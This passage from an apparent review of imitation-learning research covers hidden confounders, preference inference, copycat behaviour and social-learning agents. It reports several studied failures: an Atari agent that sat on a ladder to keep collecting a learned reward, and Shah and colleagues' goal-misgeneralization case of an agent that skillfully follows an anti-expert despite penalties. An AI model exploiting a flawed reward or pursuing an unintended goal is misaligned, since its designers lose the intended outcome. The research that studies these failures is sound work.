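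Their method first trains a model to predict, from the older records, what the recent history and the current price will be. It then trains a policy to produce the predicted prices from the predicted histories. Because the predictions average over the cost fluctuations, the policy doesn't learn to follow them. The policy also takes the history as input, so it can infer something about the season from past prices. The goal is a policy whose errors average to zero given the older records:

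E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

Here aₜ is the action at time t, hₜ is the history up to that time, and E stands for the average.

The researchers tested the method on a simulation of ticket pricing and on three simulated robots that had to match a changing target speed. The experts knew the target speed, but the dataset left it out. Each learner had 40 recordings of 500 steps. In the pricing task, behavioral cloning earned little more than a random policy, even with the full history. A method that corrected for the noise but didn't infer the experts' private information did better, and the new method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as k increased, and in the pricing task it had nearly disappeared at 20 steps, because records that old contained little information about the current season.

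Shao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the imitator can fall short of the expert over T steps:

shortfall ≤ T² × (c × ε × ν + 2δ)

In this formula, ε is the error left after training, ν is larger when the older records are a weaker instrument, and c reflects how the noise is distributed. δ measures how much of the expert's private information can't be inferred from the history. Because of the T², the limit is four times as high for a task that is twice as long. The method couldn't help the clone in the binary highway example, because each new value of U is an independent coin flip that can't be predicted from past footage.

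The proof holds only if the hidden noise is added to the expert's intended action and the designer knows k or an upper limit for it. Data usually can't confirm k, although statistical tests can provide indirect evidence. Shao and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable for many medical problems, where hidden factors tend to combine with decisions in more complicated ways.

Benac and colleagues estimate how much information would have to be missing for the experts' decisions to make sense, but they don't try to recover it. Their method first finds the reward function that best explains the decisions from the recorded data. It then keeps that function fixed and adds a separate adjustment for each recording, such as one patient's stay in intensive care. A penalty keeps the adjustments small, so their average size indicates how much information may be missing.

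The measure was tested on simulated navigation tasks in which the missing information was known. When a single hidden fact determined whether the agent turned left or right, the average measured size was 1.2. When one hidden fact determined two turns, it was 1.1, and when two independent facts determined a turn each, it was 2.7. The measure therefore tracked the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions it affected.

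They then hid different variables in a cancer treatment simulator and in real records of patients with low blood pressure in intensive care:

| Task | What the learner could see | Decisions explained without adjustments | Decisions explained with adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one weak variable | 94% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 92% | 97% | 0.91 |
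| Cancer simulator | Time only | 88% | 96% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak variables | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

In the intensive care data, variables with little bearing on treatment barely changed the size, while the full set of recorded variables cut it by more than half. The higher percentages with adjustments are less impressive than they look, because each adjustment is fitted to the same decisions it is then used to explain.

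The estimate also assumes that the clinicians' decisions were nearly optimal. If two doctors treat identical patients differently out of habit, the method counts the difference as missing information. A size of 5.63 could reflect what clinicians saw at the bedside, their mistakes, or both.

### Preferences and mistakes

The doctors in the blood-pressure example looked mistaken only because the dataset was incomplete. But even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation isn't enough to separate their preferences from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by modeling a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R represents what the person wants, and p turns those wants into behavior and includes all of the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting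 policy, p(R).

For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. A person who always reaches for the mug may want the mug and be good at getting it, may want the glass and choose the wrong object every time, or may want nothing and reach for mugs by reflex. All three descriptions predict the same behavior, so further observation can't rule any of them out. The noisy-rationality formula has the same ambiguity if β can be negative, because reversing the signs of both β and the values leaves every probability unchanged.

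Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that any policy a robot follows would do badly under some possible reward function. Under that function, the policy's shortfall would be at least half the worst shortfall that any policy could have under any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One of the simplest explanations is that the person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, because it requires little more than a description of their behavior. A realistic account of the person's wishes and biases is longer. Reversing both the wishes and the planner in such an account adds almost nothing to its length, so choosing the simpler explanation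 doesn't distinguish a preference from its opposite. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first theorem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

People nevertheless infer one another's wishes all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, and conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. For example, if someone picks up the glass, says "oops" and swaps it for the mug, most observers decide the glass was a mistake. But the "oops" is only more behavior, and someone who wanted the glass but was hiding that preference might say the same thing. Observers dismiss that possibility because they assume people usually mean what they say. A robot's designers could build in the same assumption, although no amount of behavioral data would prove it correct.

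Such assumptions don't have to be very detailed to be useful. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that a learner often did much better knowing only the type of a person's irrationality than assuming noisy rationality. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality could lead to conclusions so poor that the learner would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its initial guess.

Irrational behavior can reveal more about what a person wants than rational behavior, as the paper found in three simulated settings. For instance, a rational person may walk to the far cupboard for a mug whether they like tea a little or a lot. Someone who gives up too easily may go only if they like it a lot, so their choice shows more about how much they like tea. But the observer has to know that they give up easily, and needs a precise model of this bias to get the full benefit.

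Mistakes also matter when the person is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent whose average performance approaches the best possible over time. Without further assumptions, an observer can work out only the agent's preferred action in each situation, not how it ranks the alternatives. If the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it takes good alternatives more often than bad ones, the observer can estimate the whole reward function, with a guaranteed limit on the error that depends on how often the agent visits each situation. The paper notes that people don't fit this model perfectly, because a learner who did would already have to know the exact value of every action.

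### Means mistaken for ends

Even if a robot knows that a person chose something deliberately, it may not know why. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine that Alice's AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them but wants to be healthy. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

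Their main example has three states, which in a kitchen could be an idle room, a boiling kettle and a cup of tea. The idle room has a reward of 0, the boiling kettle has a reward of −1 because it uses electricity, and the tea has a large reward, M. After the tea, the kitchen becomes idle again. A robot that tries to start the next cup succeeds with a small probability, ε, at each step. Once the kettle is boiling, the robot can either make the tea or keep the kettle boiling.

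Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. A robot that always tries to make tea spends an average of 15 out of every 17 steps in the idle room, one with the kettle and one with the tea. It earns (0 − 1 + 20)/17, or about 1.12 per step. This is the best policy. The worst is to keep the kettle boiling forever, which earns −1 per step.

The boiling kettle nevertheless has a high value, because tea comes next. An appendix by Marklund and colleagues gives the equations for calculating the values. If the idle room has a value of 0, the kettle has a value of 16.8 and the tea 18.9. A robot that mistakes these values for rewards would never make tea, because it would expect to earn 16.8 per step by keeping the kettle boiling and only 2.1 by making tea.

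Partial confusion is enough to cause this failure. Suppose the robot's reward function is a weighted average of the true reward and the value. With these numbers, the robot gets stuck at the kettle once the value's weight reaches about 13 percent. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, a weight of just over 0.2 percent is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of confusion, however small, leads to the worst outcome if M is large enough and ε small enough.

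A common way of training reward models can produce this confusion even if the data on people's choices contain no hidden confounders. The method assumes that people comparing two short clips prefer the one with the higher total reward, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Someone who wants tea will probably choose a clip that ends with a boiling kettle over one that ends in an idle kitchen, and the reward model will assign reward to the boiling kettle itself.

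Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge clips in this way, and each comparison covers a single step from the same starting state, the reward model learns the value function instead of the reward, apart from a constant. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states. With longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value, which can still trap the robot.

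Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained with a learned reward function climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, apparently because the function gave a high score for being close to success. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent could collect the final reward only once but could collect the learned reward on the ladder indefinitely.

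The theorem about small amounts of confusion covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They expect problems mainly where the rewarding states are hard to revisit and a penalized step toward them is easy to repeat. A robot that kept putting mugs within a person's reach would be less of a problem if the person could pick one up and drink.

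Scoring each action by comparing it with the best available one would avoid the trap in principle. In the kitchen example, making the tea would score 0, and each extra step with the boiling kettle would score about −2.1. Marklund and colleagues note that such a reward function leaves the best policy unchanged if it is exact, but that agents trained on learned approximations of it have performed poorly in experiments.

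## Experiments with imitators that can see the demonstrator's previous action

The clone in the tail-light example fails because the footage leaves out something the driver saw. An imitator can also fail because its input contains a trace of what the demonstrator has just done.

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. They imagine two identical networks trained on the same driving recordings, one that sees the windshield and the dashboard and one that sees the same view with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well, but only the network with the masked dashboard can drive.

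The driver brakes because a pedestrian steps out, and braking turns on the brake light. The light is still off in the first frame of a stop, but in every later frame it is on while the driver is still braking. The light and the braking therefore occur together almost perfectly, and a single frame doesn't show which came first.

Suppose a one-minute recording has 600 frames and includes three stops. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it is right in 99 percent of frames. A rule that looks for pedestrians and is right in 97 percent of frames would seem worse. But on the road, the light shows the car's own braking instead of a skilled driver's. A car that follows the first rule never starts to brake, because the light never comes on.

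An intervention, such as switching the light on and off by hand, would expose the mistake, because the driver would keep braking for pedestrians and ignore the light. Ordinary recordings contain no such intervention. De Haan and colleagues call it causal misidentification, or causal confusion, when an imitator mistakes something else for the cause of an expert's actions.

### Better prediction, worse control

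The experiments in the paper put the demonstrator's previous action directly into the input. The tasks were MountainCar (in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. For each task, the researchers trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations, which were produced by programs rather than people. In MountainCar and Hopper, one network received the previous action and the other received random noise in its place. In the Atari games, one network saw the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen, and the other saw the ordinary screen.

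All the networks predicted held-out demonstrations with almost no error. As the number of demonstrations grew, the networks that weren't given the previous action came close to the expert's score, while those that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better than the network without it, but played worse.

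De Haan and colleagues also reproduce figures from an earlier driving study in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both of the study's imitators received an overhead view of the road, but only one also received its own car's recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
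| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot (by ±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without), so they would be weak evidence on their own. A car's recent positions also reveal information besides its last action, so copying may not explain the whole difference. The Atari and Hopper results are easier to interpret because those experiments changed only one input.

### Selecting the inputs that matter

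The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose has two stages. If there are n input variables, and each either influences the expert or doesn't, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. Their version of Hopper has 14 variables and therefore 16,384 graphs. Training a policy for each would take too long, so they train one network to stand in for all of them. For each training example they draw a random mask G, a list of zeros and ones, and use it to blank out some of the inputs:

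π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

Here X is the input, ⊙ multiplies each variable by its mask entry, and f is the network, which also receives the mask. After training, setting the brake light's entry to 0 gives a policy that ignores the light.

The second stage chooses a mask. The demonstrations can't settle the choice, since a policy that uses the light predicts them very well, so the learner needs new evidence. One way to get it is by trial. The learner acts for a whole episode with one mask, records the total reward, and repeats this with others. A linear regression estimates how much each variable raises or lowers the reward, and these estimates, w, determine which masks the learner tries next:

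p(G) ∝ exp(w · G)

Masks that include a harmful input become rarer, and the learner finally keeps the most probable mask. The regression scores each variable separately, so the learner doesn't have to try every combination, but it could miss inputs that help only when used together.

The other way is to ask the expert. The learner collects situations by acting with random masks and picks those in which different masks lead to the most different actions. For the car, one such situation might be a pedestrian in the road while the brake light is off. The expert says what to do in each situation, and the learner favors masks whose policies match the expert's answers.

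On MountainCar and Hopper, selection by trial found the true causes within tens of episodes and nearly closed the gap caused by the extra input. A rival method that repeatedly compares the imitator's behavior with the expert's needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Expert queries also helped on both tasks. DAgger, a standard method in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches, needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

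Images were harder because no single pixel is a cause. The researchers first trained another network to compress each Atari screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which they hoped would each describe one aspect of the game. Selection by trial matched the comparison network on two of the three games, and in Pong it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number in the corner of the screen. Expert queries didn't work on any of the games. When the researchers deliberately mixed the MountainCar variables together, the reward also fell, from −137 to −145 with selection by trial and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

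Selection by trial also needs a reward at the end of each episode, which imitation usually doesn't need. The designers of a kitchen robot could supply this reward only if they already had a way to score whether the robot had done what the person wanted.

### Hiding the previous action

A simpler method is to drop the suspect inputs at random during training so that the network can't depend on them. In experiments by de Haan and colleagues, this helped on MountainCar and Hopper, but less than selecting a mask did, and it helped on only one of the Atari games.

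Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named the copycat problem and studied it without adding the previous action to the input by hand. They trained imitators on six simulated robots using only the joint positions from the last two frames. Two frames are useful because they show how fast the joints are moving, but they also reveal what the demonstrator just did. To detect copying, the researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's on all six robots, and on Hopper the prediction error was about eight times smaller. One walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some imitators trained on a running robot never started moving.

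Their remedy trains two networks against each other. An encoder summarizes the two frames for the policy, and an adversary tries to work out the previous action from the summary. The encoder learns to make the adversary fail. But removing every trace of the previous action would also remove much of what the policy needs, since the next action is usually similar. The researchers therefore tell the adversary the correct next action, so that the encoder gains nothing by hiding what the two actions have in common. It learns to maximize

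H(previous action | summary, next action)

where H is the adversary's remaining uncertainty. A further penalty discourages the encoder from passing on information that the policy doesn't need.

The table gives the average reward on three of the robots.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from one frame | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Cloning from two frames | 293 | 592 | 820 |
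| Two frames, history dropped at random | 223 | 283 | 406 |
| Selecting inputs, as in de Haan and colleagues | 145 | 474 | 714 |
| Hiding the previous action | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger with 1,000 expert queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

Hiding the previous action worked best among the methods that learn only from recordings. On Hopper, a version without the extra penalty made roughly ten times the error of ordinary cloning when predicting the expert's next action, but earned more than twice the reward. On a simulated humanoid, no method came near the expert's performance. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method helped little when the input was images.

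*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studied imitators that see images, using the driving simulator CARLA. The expert's controls hardly changed in 69 percent of the recorded steps, so copying the previous action was usually right. Imitators that saw past images often stopped for an obstacle and never started again, a failure researchers also call the inertia problem.

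Their network has two branches. A memory branch sees the past images and learns to predict only the change in the expert's action, a task where knowing the previous action helps little. A policy branch combines the memory branch's summary with the current image to choose an action. In heavy traffic on 25 routes in four kinds of weather, this network completed an average of 52 drives. Cloning from past images completed 34, dropping the history at random 36, and the adversarial method 31. Cloning from the current image alone completed 13, so even an imitator prone to copying did better with the history.

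Chuang and colleagues then took moments when the car was moving and the network had chosen to keep going, and replaced every past image with the current one, as if the car had been standing still. Although the road ahead had not changed, the ordinary imitator now chose to stop in 41 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for the two-branch network.

### Confused causes or too little data

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute that these imitators are confused about causes. They point out that the supposed confounder in de Haan and colleagues' experiments is the previous state and action, which the learner can observe. If the recordings covered every situation, including many in which the brake light is on and the driver has no reason to brake, a flexible enough network would learn the driver's real rule by ordinary cloning.

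On this account, the trouble comes from limited data or a limited model, combined with feedback. The imitator's action affects its next input, so one wrong action can lead to another. A car that brakes by mistake receives its braking as input and keeps braking. If an imitator errs with probability ε at each of T steps, the upper bound on its total extra loss is T²ε for ordinary cloning. The bound can be as low as Tε if an expert labels the situations the imitator reaches. For ε = 0.1 percent and T = 100, the bounds are 10 and 0.1.

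Spencer and colleagues recommend different remedies depending on the model and the recordings:

- If the model can represent the expert's rule exactly, the designers should collect more data and avoid restricting the model.
- If it can't, but the expert at least occasionally visited every situation the imitator will reach, a simulator is enough. The designers run the imitator in it, estimate which situations it reaches more often than the expert did, give the recorded examples of those situations more weight, and retrain.
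- If the imitator will reach situations that the expert never visited, it needs an expert who can say what to do there.

In support, they show that plain cloning from 25 demonstrations nearly matched the expert on most of seven standard tasks. They also report that, with stronger training and different networks, cloning gave reasonable results in some experiments where others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found it weak. But the standard tasks were too easy to show whether the reweighting method improves on cloning.

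De Haan and colleagues agree with Spencer and colleagues that relying on the wrong input does no harm until the imitator's situations differ from the expert's. Spencer and colleagues accept that hidden information, like the tail light, would hurt an imitator however much data it had. In practice, they differ on what to do about the dashboard. De Haan and colleagues would find the misleading input and remove it, while Spencer and colleagues would keep it and find examples in which the dashboard light is on without a need to brake, or off when braking is needed. Removing the input can be a problem because a policy often needs to know its past actions to move smoothly. Finding enough examples is also hard, since nobody can ask a human driver to demonstrate every dangerous situation.

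### Newer planners and robots

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) object in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* that earlier driving tests reused scenes in which the car's past largely determines its future. They took 3,888 real scenes and added new destinations that the car could reach by turning or changing lanes, making about 9,100 test cases. The planner saw the same one second of history for every destination in a scene, then drove in a simulator where its actions determined what came next.

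A planner trained by imitation reached 51 percent of the original destinations and 21 percent of those in the enlarged set. If the enlarged set still contains all the original destinations, those successes alone would account for nearly all of the 21 percent. But this planner followed its most probable path regardless of the destination, so the drop doesn't prove that it was copying its past motion. In a fairer comparison, the planner followed whichever of its six predicted paths ended nearest the destination and reached 31 percent.

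Adding reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, raised this to 50 percent. The combined planner had learned to respond to a new destination but not to get there safely. Collisions rose from 16 to 22 percent of cases, and departures from the road rose from 9 to 27 percent.

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, compared older robot-arm policies, which predict a single best action, with newer diffusion policies, which refine random noise into an action. Like Wen and colleagues, they measured how well each action could be predicted from the previous one. The older policies' actions were more predictable than the expert's, as the copycat problem implies, but the diffusion policies' actions were far less predictable, which suggests that these policies made too little use of what they had just done.

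Torne and colleagues train the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones, so that it has to retain information about them. This is nearly the opposite of hiding the previous action. On four real-world tasks that require memory, such as replacing one mug with another, these policies succeeded 70 percent of the time on average. Policies without history succeeded 15 percent of the time, and policies that received the history without this training almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

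This remedy worked less consistently for Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*. They tested it on four real tasks, including a mug replacement and a search through drawers for a key:

| What the policy received | Average success |
|---|---|
| Current images only | 14.4% |
| Full history | 12.8% |
| Full history, trained to reconstruct past actions | 31.8% |
| Current images and selected key moments | 53.6% |

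Training the robot to reconstruct past actions didn't help in the drawer search, where every attempt failed. The arm pulls away from a drawer in the same way whether the drawer was empty or the arm failed to grasp the key, so the movement doesn't reveal which happened. In a task that involved scooping marshmallows into a bowl, a robot given the full history without this training sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

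Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that any set of demonstrations can cover only a small share of possible histories. To test this, they took a simulated robot that typed a password and trained it to track how many buttons it had pressed, which was what it needed to know. Its count became more accurate on new expert recordings. But when the robot acted for itself, the count's accuracy fell from 86 to 18 percent, and the robot's success rate fell from 56 to 19 percent. Training the policy to predict longer sequences of actions helped, but a large gap remained.

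Their own method uses a vision-language model to pick out a few important moments, such as the opening of a drawer. The policy sees only those moments and the current images. Many different histories then look alike to it, so the demonstrations cover more of the situations it will meet. On the mug task, a policy with the full history caught up once it had enough demonstrations. That result supports Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis, though removing inputs still took fewer demonstrations. *Workspace Models* (2026), a later paper on robot memory, still lists causal confusion and copycat behavior among the risks of long histories, and notes that robot data are usually too scarce to overcome them.

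### Learning from an operator's takeovers

An operator watching a robot can take over when it is about to fail. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) use these takeovers to train a small network that corrects a large robot model's actions without changing the model itself. At each step, the large model outputs an action b, and the small network adds a correction Δ. During a takeover, the correction should have been h − b, where h is the operator's action.

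The troublesome input in this case is the robot's own proposal. It seems sensible to show the small network the action it has to correct. But if the network sees b along with the camera images and joint positions x, its error is

Δ(b, x) − (h − b) = [b + Δ(b, x)] − h

The expression in square brackets is the complete action the robot would carry out, so the network has exactly the same error as one that learns the operator's whole action from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that the two learning problems have matching solutions for any training data. The small network can cancel the proposal by copying it with the sign reversed, and then has to learn the whole task from a few takeovers, in situations where the larger model failed.

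They solve this by withholding the proposed action and giving the network only the size of the proposed step. In a real test with three kinds of plug and only 30 attempts per method, the large model alone inserted the plug into its socket 3 times (10.0 percent). After two hours of human takeovers, the corrected robot succeeded 16 times (53.3 percent). Retraining the large model with the same two hours of data added to its training set gave 6 successes (20.0 percent).

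The researchers isolated the effect of the input in a simulated task, placing a soft pad on a target. The large model succeeded 57.5 percent of the time alone and 95.0 percent with the correction. When the researchers gave the small network the proposed action as input, success fell to 40.0 percent, worse than with no correction.

The theorem doesn't fully explain this result. If the large model always proposed the same action for the same images and joint positions, a sufficiently powerful small network could infer the proposal from them, and the same equivalence would hold without the extra input. Withholding the proposal probably helps by making it harder for the small network to learn to cancel it, much as less available features are harder to learn in the experiments on shortcuts. Learning the operator's whole action isn't bad in itself, but it fails here because two hours of takeovers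 are too little data.

A takeover also contains details that the operator doesn't intend as instruction. People move a robot slowly when they make fine adjustments by remote control, and a network trained on their exact actions learns to move slowly too. Guo and colleagues therefore take the path from the operator and the length of each step from the large model. Without this change, success on the pad task dropped from 95.0 to 77.5 percent. They also treat every moment without a takeover as a sign that the robot's action was acceptable, which is reasonable only if the operator watches closely and steps in whenever something is wrong.

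## Experiments with agents that learn beside an expert

Imitators copy because their training rewards them for matching a demonstrator. Some researchers instead put a learner in the same simulated world as an expert and reward the learner only for its own results. The learner can watch the expert, but copying helps only if it leads to more reward.

In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) built a grid world of this kind called Goal Cycle. An agent has to keep visiting three identical tiles in a hidden order. It earns 1 point for the first tile it enters and 1 for each later tile in the right order, and it loses 1.5 points for a wrong tile. After the first tile, a guess at the next one is right half the time, so guessing loses a quarter of a point on average. The experts were agents that had mastered the task by training on versions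 with smaller penalties. They had no special information, so they also had to find the order by trial and error.

Agents that trained alone all learned to enter one tile and stop. Agents that trained beside experts with ordinary reinforcement learning did the same, because watching an expert brought them no reward to learn from. The researchers then also trained the learners to predict the next image they would see, which depends partly on how the expert moves. Most of the five learners trained this way outscored the experts. They waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, and followed it once the order was clear.

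When the experts were imperfect, only one of five learners outscored them. When wrong tiles carried no penalty, the learners had little reason to watch the experts and explored for themselves. The habit of watching still helped in two new environments, a world with four tiles and a maze, both with new experts. There the learners did better than agents trained alone and behavioral clones of the original experts.

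The learners also came to depend on the experts. Ndousse and colleagues regularly tested one learner without experts during training. At first it did well alone, but after about 500,000 episodes its solo score began to fall, and it stopped exploring when no expert was there. They then continued training it from about that point, with 75 percent of the episodes solo. After this, the agent did well alone and still used experts when they were present. It also outscored agents trained only alone, though those agents did poorly and never got past one tile.

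### An agent that remembers the route

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent that could learn from an expert within a single episode and then continue without the expert. They replaced the grid with a three-dimensional world of bumpy ground and obstacles, and the tiles with colored spheres. The correct order of the spheres changes from episode to episode, and its reverse also counts. With n spheres, an agent that picks an order at random has a 2/(n − 1)! chance of being right, or 1 in 3 for four spheres and 1 in 12 for five.

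The agent earns 1 point for the first sphere and for each correct one after it. It loses 1 point for a wrong sphere, which then counts as the new start of the sequence. It senses its surroundings with a simulated laser scanner and also receives its latest reward as an input. The expert is a scripted bot with access to the correct order.

The agent has a memory, and its training has three other features. With expert dropout, the bot disappears from the agent's view and reappears at random moments, so the agent earns more reward if it remembers the route. An "attention loss" penalizes the agent for errors in predicting the bot's position relative to its own. The agent never receives the true position as an input, so it has to track the bot through its scanner. An automatic curriculum makes the worlds harder when the agent is learning well from the bot and easier when it isn't.

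In simpler worlds without the curriculum, agents that lacked the bot, the memory or the attention loss scored nothing. Agents trained without dropout learned to follow the bot but couldn't continue after it left.

To measure how much an agent gets from the expert, the researchers compare its scores under three conditions:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

CT stands for cultural transmission and E is the expert's score. A_full is the agent's score with the expert present throughout, A_half its score when the expert leaves halfway, and A_solo its score alone. If the expert scores 20, for example, three idealized agents would have these results:

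| Agent | Expert throughout | Expert for half | Alone | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task without help | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows but doesn't remember | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |

In a small, flat world with four spheres and no curriculum, a single agent went through all three stages. Its CT rose to 0.75, then approached 1, then fell back toward 0 while its score kept rising, because it had learned to find the order by experimenting. With the curriculum, the agent never reached the last stage, because the worlds kept getting harder and it continued to need the expert.

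The finished agent could also learn from a person. Bhoopchand and colleagues recorded a team member walking the correct routes and replayed the recordings in worlds the agent had not trained in. CT reached 0.85 in empty worlds with four spheres. After the demonstrator left, the agent kept scoring well for several periods of 900 steps, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps.

The researchers tested whether an agent does better beside an expert merely because the expert's presence prompts it to act. They had the expert bot demonstrate only one of the two correct directions. Over 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction it had seen.

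The agent also remembered wrong routes. When the bot demonstrated a wrong order and then disappeared, the agent kept visiting the spheres in that order and incurring penalties. In another episode, the bot showed a correct route for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one. The agent followed it onto the wrong route, even though the agent had just been earning rewards on the correct one.

### The anti-expert test

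Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, studied this weakness by pairing the same agent with three different partners: the usual expert, one that acted at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. Each pairing ran 100 times in worlds with obstacles and five spheres, and the partner stayed visible for the whole episode.

The agent typically visited the spheres correctly on its first try when it was with the expert, but it kept following when it was with the anti-expert and did far worse than a random policy. An agent earns 10 points for following the expert into ten spheres. If it follows the anti-expert into ten, it earns 1 point for the first and loses 9 for the rest, a total of −8, whereas acting at random or standing still would usually earn 0 or 1.

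The agent received these penalties as inputs, so it had the information it needed to change its behavior. Shah and colleagues would have wanted the agent to follow its partner to the second sphere, receive a negative reward there, and start looking for the right order itself.

The search would not have been hard. A penalty for going from one sphere to another means that the two are not neighbors in the correct cycle, so two of the remaining three spheres must be right. An anti-expert that tours all five spheres, making only wrong moves, even reveals the entire correct cycle, because five spheres form ten pairs and the correct cycle consists of the five pairs that the wrong tour leaves out. As with people who reach for things to clear them away, the cue is still informative, but the agent has learned the wrong way to use it.

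### A wrong goal or a missing skill

Shah and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization, which occurs when a model in a new situation is capable of doing what its designers intended but behaves as though it were pursuing something else. The reward in training was correct, since the agent earned points only for visiting the right spheres. In the new situation, the agent still steered skillfully around obstacles, but it used that skill to copy its partner.

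For contrast, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent, which they count as a failure of capability. A model that loses its skills often achieves little, but one that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that acts at random.

Bhoopchand and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the behavior, which is that the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. With those experts, "follow your partner" and "follow your partner unless it loses you points" earned the same reward, so training did not correct the shortcut of always following. The curriculum probably made this worse, because it adjusted the worlds to keep the expert useful.

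The two accounts are compatible. Shah and colleagues trace goal misgeneralization to this kind of ambiguity in training, and their definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or want anything. The simpler account explains why the agent learned to follow, and "goal misgeneralization" describes how it failed when following no longer earned reward. The test doesn't show that the agent recognized the penalties as a sign of a bad partner and chose to ignore them.

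It is less certain that the agent meets the other half of the definition. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a little more training would teach it the task much faster than training from scratch would. The capabilities they list for this agent are moving through the world and imitating another agent, and neither is enough to discover an order by trial and error. The agent couldn't solve the task in an episode that Bhoopchand and colleagues ran without a bot. A missing skill may therefore partly explain its failure with the anti-expert. Briefly retraining it with anti-experts would help settle this, as would testing the agent that had learned to experiment in the small, flat world.

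A missing skill can't fully explain the agent's behavior, because the agent could have stopped after the first sphere and kept its 1 point. It also repeated wrong routes after its partner had left, so it had not simply learned to stay close to another player. Both results fit the goal that Shah and colleagues attribute to it, "imitate the demonstration".

### Training with less reliable partners

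Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training the agent with a wider range of partners, including noisy experts and experts that pursue different objectives, so that it might learn when to follow and when to explore. Shah and colleagues endorse the idea but tested the general principle in a different game, CoinRun, where the player runs through a level to collect a coin. An agent that had always found the coin at the far right during training ran to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere. An agent trained with the coin at varying positions within only the last 20 percent of the level learned to collect it anywhere.

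That is encouraging, but the designers knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that it is much harder to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before a system is in use. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the work on the sphere-visiting agent, also reports that the agent copies wrong routes, and it still only proposes varied partners.

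Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried part of the remedy in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. They trained agents beside an expert that knew the answer but sometimes acted on corrupted information, so it sometimes moved with apparent purpose toward the wrong thing. Each episode had several attempts at the same problem, and the expert was always visible in the first, less often in each later one, and never in the last. In testing, the best agent of each generation replaced the expert for the next.

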